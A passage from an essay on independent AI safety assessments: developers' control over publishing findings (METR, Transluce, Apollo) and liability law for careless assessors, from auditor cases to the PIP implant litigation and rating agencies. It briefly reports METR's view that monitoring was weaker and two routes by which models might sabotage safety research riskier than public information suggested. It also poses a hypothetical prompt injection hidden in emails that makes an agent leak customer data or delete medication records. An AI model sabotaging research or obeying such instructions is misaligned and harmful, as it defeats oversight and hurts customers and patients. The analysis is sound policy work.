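Developers also filter outside testers' findings when reporting them in their own documents. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI answered that it reports these findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

Approval rights can mislead readers even if the developer never changes a word. Suppose an assessor has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model. If the developer commissions one report and has to publish it, an unsafe model will get a public pass 20% of the time. If it commissions three reports from assessors whose errors are independent, and may block any of them, the chance of having at least one pass to publish rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). METR's published reports kept their conclusions, which is reassuring about METR, but this cannot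 show how often developers block reports, since nobody outside sees the blocked ones.

Until October 2026, Anthropic's reviewers worked under similar conditions. METR's review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October, was commissioned under the old terms, which let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut nothing and that METR changed only small points of wording and improved some of its experimental methods. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

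METR also compared the private version of the August report with the public one. The private version included examples of past worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring system had responded. After reading them, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker, and that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier, than public information suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. In an earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them.

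*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, shows how a statement can mislead without being false. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders could not have noticed the difference, because it lay entirely in the uncertainty that Anthropic left out.

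Anthropic changed its terms on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let outsiders see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team, excluding customer data, legally privileged documents and, in most cases, the internal design of its models.

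According to 春夏冬, Anthropic sorts assessors into three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier see what Anthropic selects for a narrow question and need its approval to publish. Middle-tier assessors see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but they can state publicly whether they thought a removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has the widest access and the same publication rights as the middle tier. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to an agreed category. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described this as Anthropic keeping the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

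OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company may redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. In September it had listed seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense if a finding would show attackers how to break a safeguard, but if the finding is about the company's conduct, the delay mostly means that people keep using the system without knowing about it.

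*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the conditions of the lab's six-week pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, while Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and can state whether those restrictions affected its conclusions. But it may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it has access to at least one of them. An alarming result from that model would go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the complete report, but not to the public.

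Apollo Research accepted a different set of limits for its four-month pilot with a team of six. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose OpenAI's refusal to attest. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

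| Agreement | Can the developer block publication? | What it can keep out | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's published excerpts (2025) | Yes, by withholding written approval | Confidential information, including the tester's own work product | The contract terms are confidential |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Yes | Any part | METR disclosed the terms in its review |
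| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | No | Information in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls in them | The access it received and its view of the redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Only for internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Requests refused and the effect of restrictions on its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, and employee discussions without attestation | The effect of redactions and any refusal to attest |

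The newer agreements are an improvement because METR or Transluce can now report that a redaction weakened its case. Readers can then trust the remaining evidence less and ask the developer to explain the redaction. They still depend on the assessor to report the problem, which is easier for a nonprofit that takes no fee from the developer than for a firm that wants another contract next year.

Critics have mostly objected to how limited the access is. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported researchers' complaint that the programme "falls far short" of this. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, agreed but welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily. Transluce itself states that its access is not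 comparable to an employee's.

Readers can compare such arrangements only if assessors describe them in the same way. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for this kind of work, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A report that follows the standard describes the contract's effects without disclosing the contract, which may be as much as most developers will allow. AEF-1 does not address what the assessor owes if it is wrong.

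### Why assessors disclaim

Assessors have reasons for their disclaimers beyond a wish to escape blame, and the reasons justify some clauses much better than others.

An assessor's fee is tiny compared with the harm an AI system might do, and a single large damages award could bankrupt most firms. Firms usually insure against this risk, but insurers have been seeking permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly one way or the other. An assessor whose policy excluded claims about AI would have to pay them itself. This is a good reason to cap liability at an amount the firm can insure or afford. It does not justify capping liability at the fee if the firm could buy more cover, and it does not help a reader who wants to know how carefully the firm worked.

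The standards for dealings between AI companies and outside assessors are also "nascent", according to Brundage and colleagues, so an AI assessor can't be sure what a court would later call reasonable care. When an investor accuses a financial auditor of carelessness, by contrast, a court can compare the work with decades of detailed auditing rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practice, but want lawmakers to avoid leaving a "liability gap". Immature methods are a good reason to publish the method and its weaknesses, as METR does when it lists the evidence it saw, but a poor reason for an "as is" clause, which would be just as uninformative if the science were perfect.

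Assessors also depend on developers for their facts and cannot control what happens after the report appears. A developer may withhold a document or retrain the model the following week. Specific clauses on scope and date deal with both problems. A blanket exclusion of liability would also cover errors the assessor made during the assessment with all the documents available.

The remaining reason for disclaimers is that an assessor cannot know who will read a published report or what they will do with it. METR might write for AI researchers and find a hospital's purchasing manager citing the result. A commercial assessor sets its fee for one client but could face claims from thousands of companies that paid it nothing. Restricted-use clauses address this by limiting the audience, and release letters by making each new reader give up a claim. Judges had the same concern long before AI, when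 they decided which third parties could sue a careless accountant.

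## Who can sue an assessor that was wrong

A client can sue a careless assessor for breaking their contract. Anyone else must first show that the assessor owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation not to harm them through carelessness. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law, everyone owes this duty by default to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of bodily injury or property damage. The duty doesn't come from a contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it. The paper is about AI developers, and it reports little if any case law even on the companies that build general-purpose models. The closest guides for assessors are cases about accountants, product testers and certifiers.

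Courts are much more cautious about purely financial loss, where someone loses money without injury or property damage. Thousands of people can read one careless report and each lose any amount of money by acting on it, whereas a careless driver can hit only a limited number of cars.

### Financial loss in American law

Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the classic argument for limiting who can sue an auditor for negligence in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche had certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, that showed a net worth of more than $1 million. Stern was actually insolvent, and its accounts included about $700,000 of fake customer debts. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not which lenders. Ultramares lent money after seeing a copy and lost it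 when Stern went bankrupt. Cardozo rejected its negligence claim because accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let Ultramares sue for fraud, which an auditor can commit by certifying figures without genuinely believing them.

In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), Cardozo ruled that a buyer could recover from weighers hired by the seller. A seller of beans had hired professional weighers and told them to send the buyer a copy of the weight certificate. They overstated the weight by nearly 12,000 pounds, and the buyer recovered what it had overpaid. The weighers had produced the certificate only for that buyer, so neither the class of claimants nor the amount of liability was indeterminate.

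In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the same court turned the difference between these cases into a test. Accountants owe a duty to an outsider only if they knew their report was for a particular purpose, knew the outsider intended to rely on it, and did something that linked them to the outsider and showed they understood its reliance. Lawyers call this "near-privity", because privity is the relationship between the parties to a contract. Credit Alliance lost because Andersen had never dealt with it. In a companion case, the court let a bank sue because its staff had been in regular direct contact with the auditors.

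Most other states follow some version of § 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under § 552, the outsider needs no direct contact with the accountant. The outsider must belong to a limited group that the accountant intended to guide, or knew the client intended to guide, and must lose money by justifiably relying on the report in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence.

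New Jersey's highest court went further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), letting a business sue auditors who should have foreseen that it would rely on their report, but the state's legislature reversed most of that in 1995. California's highest court rejected the wider rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). It reasoned that an auditor sees the company from outside and depends on the client for information, so making the auditor pay for every investor's loss would be out of proportion to its fault. It also thought lenders and investors could protect themselves, for example by hiring their own auditors. The second reason applies well to a bank that can test a software agent before buying it, but poorly to anyone relying on a report about an unreleased model.

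The table applies the tests to the bank from the earlier example, which buys a certified customer-service agent. It assumes that no disclaimer exists and that the assessor was careless. The British column uses the cases discussed below.

| How the bank came to have the report | New York | § 552 | Britain | New Jersey, 1983–1995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assessor's staff took the bank through it before the purchase | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty |
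| The vendor had told the assessor that it needed a report to show to banks | No duty | Probably a duty | Arguable | Duty |
| The vendor posted it on its website for anyone to read | No duty | Probably no duty | No duty | Probably a duty |

A disclaimer of reliance adds little in New York, because most of the readers it addresses could not sue anyway. It matters more under § 552 of the *Restatement*, as two of its examples show. If a company requests an audit solely to show to Bank X, then uses it to borrow from Bank Y, the accountants are not liable to Bank Y. If the company says only that it expects to negotiate a bank loan, with Bank X in mind, and then borrows from Bank Y, they are liable. Restricted-use wording can turn the second situation into the first. It also makes it harder for a reader to argue that relying on the report was justified.

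### Financial loss in British law

The leading British case on negligent statements, Hedley Byrne v Heller, involved a disclaimer. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to commit its own money to campaigns for a client, Easipower, and asked through its bank whether Easipower could pay the sums involved. Easipower's bankers, Heller, replied free of charge, in a letter headed "without responsibility", that the company was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements". Easipower collapsed and Hedley Byrne lost about £17,000.

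In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the first time that someone who gives information carelessly can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, even if they have no contract and the loss is purely financial. The duty arises when the speaker has taken on responsibility for the information. Heller had expressly refused to do so, so Hedley Byrne got nothing. Such a disclaimer prevents the duty from arising, whereas a liability cap limits what an assessor pays after breaching one. Heller had charged no fee, so the case also suggests that a nonprofit assessor cannot count on avoiding liability merely because it works for free.

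*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) limited the duty of care according to a report's purpose. Caparo took over an electronics company, Fidelity, after seeing audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000. The House of Lords decided that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares, because the law requires an annual audit to help the shareholders together supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. A duty exists only if the author knows that the statement will reach a particular person or an identifiable class, for a particular kind of transaction, and that they are likely to rely on it.

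An assessor that issues no disclaimer may therefore owe a duty to a third party if it knows that party will receive its work. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Bannerman Johnstone Maclay*, the bank had lent money to a company, APC, on terms that required APC to send it the audited accounts each year. APC's auditors read those terms in the course of their work. When APC failed, the bank sued the auditors for more than £13 million. They argued that they had never intended the bank to rely on their audit. The Scottish courts, in 2002 and on appeal in 2005, held that knowledge could be enough to create a duty and let the claim go forward. They also considered it important that the auditors had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank once they knew it would get the accounts.

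British accountants responded by adding a standard paragraph to their audit reports accepting responsibility only to the company and its members. That paragraph defeated a £45 million claim in *Barclays Bank v. Grant Thornton* (2015), where the judge thought a large bank could be expected to read and understand two sentences at the top of a report.

British judges will not enforce every such notice. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that disclaims liability for negligence must show that the disclaimer is reasonable, and it can't disclaim liability for death or personal injury at all. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender missed that a chimney had lost its support, and the chimney later fell through the roof. The buyer had paid for the valuation and received a copy with a disclaimer on it. The Lords found the disclaimer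 unreasonable because the surveyor knew that buyers of cheap houses rarely commission a second survey, and could insure against mistakes at little cost. A small business that buys a certified AI agent because it can't afford its own tests looks more like that buyer than like Barclays.

### Physical harm

The rules on injury start from § 324A of the same *Restatement*, which covers anyone who undertakes to provide a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. A provider whose carelessness physically harms that person is liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victim, or if the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the provider.

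So an injured bystander doesn't have to show that they read or relied on the report. The client's reliance is enough, and the other two conditions don't require reliance by anyone. An AI developer that skips its own tests because an assessor has passed the model would be relying on the assessor in this sense.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court applied § 324A to product testing. A fire extinguisher whose design Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had approved exploded and injured the plaintiff. The court refused to dismiss the claim against UL, which had neither made nor sold the extinguisher. On this view, a tester that undertakes to check a design for safety must take reasonable care for the people who will be near the product.

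In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), Zayda Hanberry had relied on *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal when she bought a pair of shoes, then slipped on a vinyl floor and was hurt. Hearst, the publisher, had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A California appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had used the seal to get people to buy and made money from doing so. But the court refused to hold Hearst liable as though it had made the shoes, so she had to prove it was careless in awarding the seal.

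English courts have reached similar results, with limits. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty, even though the passenger had not relied on the certificate. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had refused to recognize a duty to cargo owners in a case about the ship *Nicholas H*. A surveyor had let the cracked ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank with cargo worth about $6 million. International shipping rules already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and the judges didn't want to upset that arrangement. A court would find it much harder to refuse a duty to an injured person than to an owner of damaged property.

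A disclaimer that the victim never saw usually cannot bind them, because giving up a right to sue requires some form of agreement and a notice can warn only people who have a chance to read it. In Britain, the 1977 Act would defeat the notice anyway if someone was injured. But the wording of the report can still affect a stranger's claim, because § 324A applies to the service that the assessor undertook. If a report states that the assessor tested for leaks of personal data and did not test the controls on medical equipment, a patient hurt by the equipment will struggle to show that the assessor undertook to protect them from it. "We accept no liability for any use of this report" does not describe what the assessor undertook, so it does not weaken that patient's claim. A specific account of the work therefore protects the assessor better than a blanket exclusion, at least against bystanders.

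Injured plaintiffs still face hard questions of proof. American courts disagree about when a careless inspection "increases" a risk, and many hold that failing to notice an existing hazard does not. Many also find that an inspector has taken over the client's duty only if the client handed it over entirely, which few developers would do. Plaintiffs therefore have the best chance if they can show that the client relied on the inspection, but a developer that had already decided to release its product did not rely on it.

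### The breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The longest test of whether people can sue a certifier they didn't hire began with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. To put the CE safety mark on its implants, PIP needed approval under EU law from a "notified body", a private certifier that a government has authorised to check products. It chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, whose French sister company supplied auditors. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, the auditors checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the regulations.

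From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone instead of the medical gel that TÜV had approved, and it hid the drums of silicone whenever the auditors came. The French health regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that year. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, as did tens of thousands abroad. More than 18,000 of the women in France have had them removed.

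A German patient named Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that surprise inspections, or a check of PIP's invoices and delivery notes, would have exposed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body such as TÜV. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that comes across evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also said that certification exists to protect patients, and left each country to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them.

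As Langenbucher recounts, national courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same firm's conduct under the same directive. In June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that TÜV had met its obligations and was entitled to rely on PIP's documents. In a later case it held that patients have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have one in tort, depending on the facts. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

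French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV in more than a decade of litigation. Distributors of the implants and several hundred patients won in the commercial court of Toulon in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

In February 2021 the Aix court ruled on a separate and much larger group of claims, and this time it found TÜV liable. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) admitted 13,456 claimants and turned away 6,205. It cited an obvious mismatch over several years between the amount of gel that PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an initial payment of €3,000 for each successful claimant. The Paris court also found against TÜV in May 2021, but only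 for implants sold between September 2006 and April 2010, and it refused hundreds of claims. TÜV's lawyer said in a statement quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin that the decision contradicted both the EU ruling of 2017 and a January 2021 judgment from the Versailles appeal court.

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld TÜV's liability in May 2023. TÜV had argued that comparing purchases with production was beyond a notified body's ordinary work. PIP bought seven other silicone gels from the same supplier, so an auditor would have had to identify the right one, calculate how much each year's implants needed and allow for old stock. The judges answered that the auditors had checked raw materials by reading the order forms, which showed too little approved gel from 2002 and none in 2004. The auditors had also recorded serious and repeated problems with sterilisation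 and complaint handling, then played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. These were the kind of warning signs covered by the EU ruling. A surprise visit in September 2006 would have found the drums, because the staff would have had no time to hide them.

The court also examined how close the certifier was to its client. TÜV's French company had dealt with PIP since 1997, and the relationship had grown steadily closer. The French company supplied the auditors and also managed the commercial side of the account, including the fee that the German certifier charged.

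The part of the decision that matters most for AI assessors concerns people with no connection to TÜV. Under French law, someone outside a contract can sue in tort if a breach of that contract harms them. Many of the claimants lived in Venezuela or Colombia, where the CE mark has no legal force, and TÜV argued that their own governments had decided to admit the implants. The court accepted that people outside Europe also trust the mark, and found that foreign sales would have stopped in September 2006 if TÜV had done its job. That was enough to connect its failure to the harm. The judges didn't ask what each woman had read or known about the certificate. They also approved compensation for anxiety, since the women had to live with the risk of early failure and with medical advice to have regular checks or, in some countries, surgery.

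TÜV's liability in principle is therefore settled in France. The remaining disputes are about dates, eligibility and money. The court sent one distributor's claim to Lyon because signs of fraud had existed before September 2006. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) faulted the Aix judges for holding TÜV responsible from April 2001. The fraud had not started by then, and the judges had themselves found that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancies in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, list two further rulings against TÜV in 2024. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards to 13 women of between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, averaging €16,555. The women's lawyers expected these awards to serve as a benchmark for the other claims.

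TÜV Rheinland's accounts show little sign of lasting commercial punishment. According to its annual report (TÜV Rheinland, 2026), its workforce grew 9% in 2025, and its medical business had the highest profit margin in its product-testing division. The company set aside €216 million that year for court proceedings that its discussion of earnings doesn't identify, but it booked an equal claim against its insurers, so its profit was unchanged. In the same year, it gained accreditation to certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

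### One careless AI assessment, four claimants

Suppose an assessor charges a software company $150,000 to test its customer-service agent. The assessor reports that the agent resisted malicious instructions hidden in emails, but its staff had carelessly run only a fraction of the planned tests. The contract caps the assessor's liability at the fee, and the report says that only the client may rely on it. The software company gives the report to a bank, which buys the agent. Attackers then use a hidden instruction to make the agent send them the account details of 40,000 of the bank's customers.

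**The developer** loses $10 million in cancelled contracts. It can sue for breach of contract, but must prove that the assessor took less care than it had promised, that proper tests would have revealed the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it. Even if it proves all this, the cap in its contract limits it to $150,000, or 1.5% of its loss. Courts usually enforce such caps between businesses, but some, including New York's, won't do so for gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that an alarm company couldn't rely on a limit in its contract if its dispatcher had been grossly negligent in ignoring signals from a burning building. If the assessor's staff knowingly reported tests they hadn't run, the developer could also claim fraud, and the cap probably wouldn't apply.

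**The bank** spends $6 million on refunds, investigations and notices to customers. It would sue for negligent misrepresentation, and would have to prove that the assessor knew banks would use the report, that its own reliance was justified, and that it would not otherwise have bought the agent. Merrick Bank brought such a claim in 2008 against Savvis, a technology company that had certified the security of a card processor before thieves stole data from the processor. The disclaimer matters most here, because the bank might well win under § 552 if the report didn't have one, but the disclaimer makes its reliance look unjustified. If the bank signed a release letter to get the report, it has almost no claim left except fraud. It would do better to sue the software company under the purchase contract, as long as that company survives the breach.

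If the bank wins, a promise by the software company to indemnify the assessor against claims by outsiders could let the assessor try to pass the bank's $6 million on to the company. American courts read such promises narrowly when the assessor was at fault, but they may enforce a clearly worded one. The software company would then pay for the assessor's carelessness, although its own claim against the assessor is capped at $150,000.

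**An investor** saw the certificate on the software company's website, bought $2 million of its shares and lost $1 million. This is the weakest of the four claims. The assessor did not know the investor, and had tested the agent to inform people who would use it, not people valuing the company. The claim would fail under *Ultramares* and *Caparo*, and in most cases under § 552, even if the report contained no disclaimer. The investor would have much hope only if the assessor had committed fraud. Investors in rated bonds have a better argument, because the purpose of a rating is to guide them, but courts have dismissed most of their suits against the agencies.

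**A bystander**, one of the bank's customers, loses $3,000 to thieves and spends weeks sorting out her accounts. She never saw the disclaimer, so it does not bind her. But Section 324A covers physical harm, and she lost only money and time. She cannot easily use § 552 either, because she didn't rely on the report. In most American states, her claim against the assessor would probably fail whatever the contract or report said, and she would have to sue the bank or the software company instead.

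Her position would change if the same failure injured someone. Suppose the software company sold the agent to a hospital, where the hidden instruction made it delete medication records, and a patient received a dangerous dose. The patient could sue under § 324A and, if the court accepted that the assessor had undertaken to protect patients, could cite the hospital's reliance on the report. The patient would also need to persuade the court that a proper test would have prevented the injury, because many people may have been careless, including the hospital and the attackers' other victims.

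The assessor would not be easy to sue under European law. Langenbucher notes that the EU's AI Act gives individuals no right to damages, and that the EU's new product liability rules let people sue software makers, including for lost data, but don't count certifiers as makers. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI, which would not have covered certifiers either. Both the bank's customer and the patient would have to rely on national law. A French court could follow the reasoning in the implant cases and ask whether the agent would have stayed on the market if the assessor had done its work. The assessor's best defence would be that it had no warning signs to follow up, but this is hard to maintain when its own records show that most of the tests never took place.

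## The defence that a rating is only an opinion

When American investors sued over losses on highly rated bonds, the rating agencies used a defence that auditors do not have. They argued that they were financial publishers whose ratings were opinions, and that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected a mistaken rating much as it protects a mistaken editorial.

The rating agencies argued that a rating is speech on a matter of public concern, because whether a company or a city can repay its debts matters to many people. Anyone who sues over such speech has to prove with evidence that it is false. But a rating is a prediction, and analysts reach it by weighing many factors that other competent analysts would weigh differently. The agencies concluded that nobody could prove a rating false.

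The agencies also had a fallback argument. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that a public official who sues over a false statement about their official conduct must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not they acted out of spite. If that standard applied to ratings, a merely careless agency would not be liable.

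The rule about provable falsehood comes from *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A newspaper column had claimed that anyone at a wrestling meet knew in his heart that the coach had lied when he testified about it. The Supreme Court let the coach's suit continue because transcripts of his testimony could show whether he had lied. It refused to exempt everything that a speaker calls an opinion, since someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts proving it. But a statement on a matter of public concern that implies no provably false fact has full protection.

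In *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1999), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, surveyed how judges had applied that test. They protected a magazine's remark that forecasts for a company's shares rested on "hype and hope", because it was too vague to check. They also protected a reporter who called a product a scam after laying out the facts behind that view, since viewers could judge for themselves. But they did not protect a broadcaster's statement that a product "didn't work", because that could be checked.

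The claim that nobody can prove a forecast wrong is much stronger for one rating than for thousands. If an agency gives a bond a 1% chance of default and the bond defaults, the agency may have been right and the investor unlucky. But if that estimate were right for each of 100 bonds, and they defaulted independently, the chance of 10 or more defaults would be less than one in ten million. Mortgage securities failed together, so the agencies could blame a single rare event, but they had claimed to estimate the risk of such an event. Few courts weighed this kind of evidence, because judges dismissed most of the suits after reading only the complaint.

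### Where the defence worked

In October 1993 the school district of Jefferson County, Colorado, refinanced some of its debt. It had used Moody's before but hired two other agencies this time. Less than two hours into the sale, after buyers had ordered nearly all the bonds, Moody's told its subscribers that it would rate the bonds anyway and that the outlook for the district's debt was "negative". It cited the state's past underfunding of schools and a new constitutional limit on taxes. Orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost $769,000. The district accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring other agencies.

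The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. The district did not dispute the facts that Moody's had stated, and it could not name a specific false statement that "negative outlook" implied. The alleged revenge made no difference, because protected speech stays protected even when ill will motivates it. But the judges warned that Moody's sells its opinions much as a lawyer sells an opinion on who owns a piece of land. They wrote that the word "opinion" would not excuse such an opinion if it had materially false components. Education Week (1996) reported that when the trial judge ruled for Moody's three years earlier, the company's president said its livelihood depended on First Amendment protection.

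The defence went furthest in the Sixth Circuit's *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), where it defeated a paying client. Compuware, a software company, had paid Moody's $225,000 in connection with a $900 million credit line. In 2002 Moody's lowered Compuware's rating by two steps, to the highest junk grade, largely because the company's revenue was falling and it had sued IBM, one of its most important partners. Compuware had borrowed nothing on the credit line and held $270 million in cash. It sued for defamation, and for breach of contract on the ground that Moody's had done the rating incompetently.

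The judges called a rating "a predictive opinion" that depends on a subjective weighing of complex factors, and found no provable fact in it. They then required proof of actual malice for the contract claim as well, because Moody's had promised only to publish a rating, not a thorough or correct one. Compuware could not prove malice. Moody's had sent Compuware a draft, made the one factual correction it requested, and asked it about the dispute with IBM. One judge dissented, objecting that only one bankruptcy court had ever applied free-speech rules to a contract in this way. That court was hearing a suit that Orange County, California, brought against S&P after the county's own bankruptcy. The county sought $2 billion and settled for $139,000.

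The majority in *Compuware* said that its ruling would not cover a broken express promise. An AI developer whose contract lists the tests the assessor must run is therefore better placed to sue than Compuware was. But the judges suspected that Compuware would not have complained if the same carelessness had produced a glowing report. Clients sue over harsh assessments, so even giving them a strong contract claim does little to deter lenient ones.

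Investors do have a reason to sue over leniency. Five Ohio public pension funds did so after buying 308 mortgage securities with AAA ratings and losing an estimated $457 million. The Sixth Circuit ruled against them in *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's Financial Services* (2012), relying on the law of negligent misrepresentation and not directly on the First Amendment. Negligent misrepresentation requires a false statement of existing fact, and the judges, citing *Compuware*, found no such statement in a rating. They also held that the agencies owed the funds no duty of care.

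They did discuss an exception, which some New York cases recognise. An analyst who publishes an opinion he doesn't hold has misstated a present fact, namely what he believes. But the funds had taken their evidence from public reports about the agencies' general practices, and had not connected any of it to any of the 308 ratings. An investor can rarely make that connection at the start of a case, because the evidence of what analysts believed is in the agency's emails, which plaintiffs usually can't demand until the judge has let the case proceed.

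### Where it failed

*LaSalle National Bank v. Duff & Phelps Credit Rating Co* (Southern District of New York, 1996) involved a smaller agency. Twenty-six institutions had bought about $200 million of bonds from subsidiaries of Towers Financial, which was allegedly running a Ponzi scheme. Duff & Phelps had rated the bonds AA, and Towers could not issue them without that rating. Duff & Phelps had also influenced the design of the bonds and spoken to some of the buyers, telling one that they were "doing fine".

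Duff & Phelps asked for the protection that another court had given S&P as a publisher. The court refused because Towers had hired Duff & Phelps to produce a rating for documents that went to a select group of institutions, whereas S&P had published for the general public. The court also refused to require actual malice, relying on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). There, a credit-reporting firm had wrongly told five subscribers, in confidence, that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court let the contractor recover damages without proving malice because the report concerned only the firm and its particular business audience.

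Duff & Phelps' own pamphlets strengthened the case against it. They described site visits, interviews with management and checks on the assets behind the bonds. The court reasoned that if the firm had done all this, it must have discovered the fraud, so it had either known its rating was false or been reckless. An assessor that advertises a rigorous process gives its critics a similar argument.

The later cases concerned structured investment vehicles, or SIVs. An SIV sells short-term notes and spends the money on longer-term assets that pay more interest. It keeps the difference in interest, but has to sell new notes continually to repay the old ones. One SIV, Cheyne, bought securities linked to subprime mortgages and collapsed in 2007. Its investors sued Moody's, S&P and Morgan Stanley, the bank that had marketed the notes.

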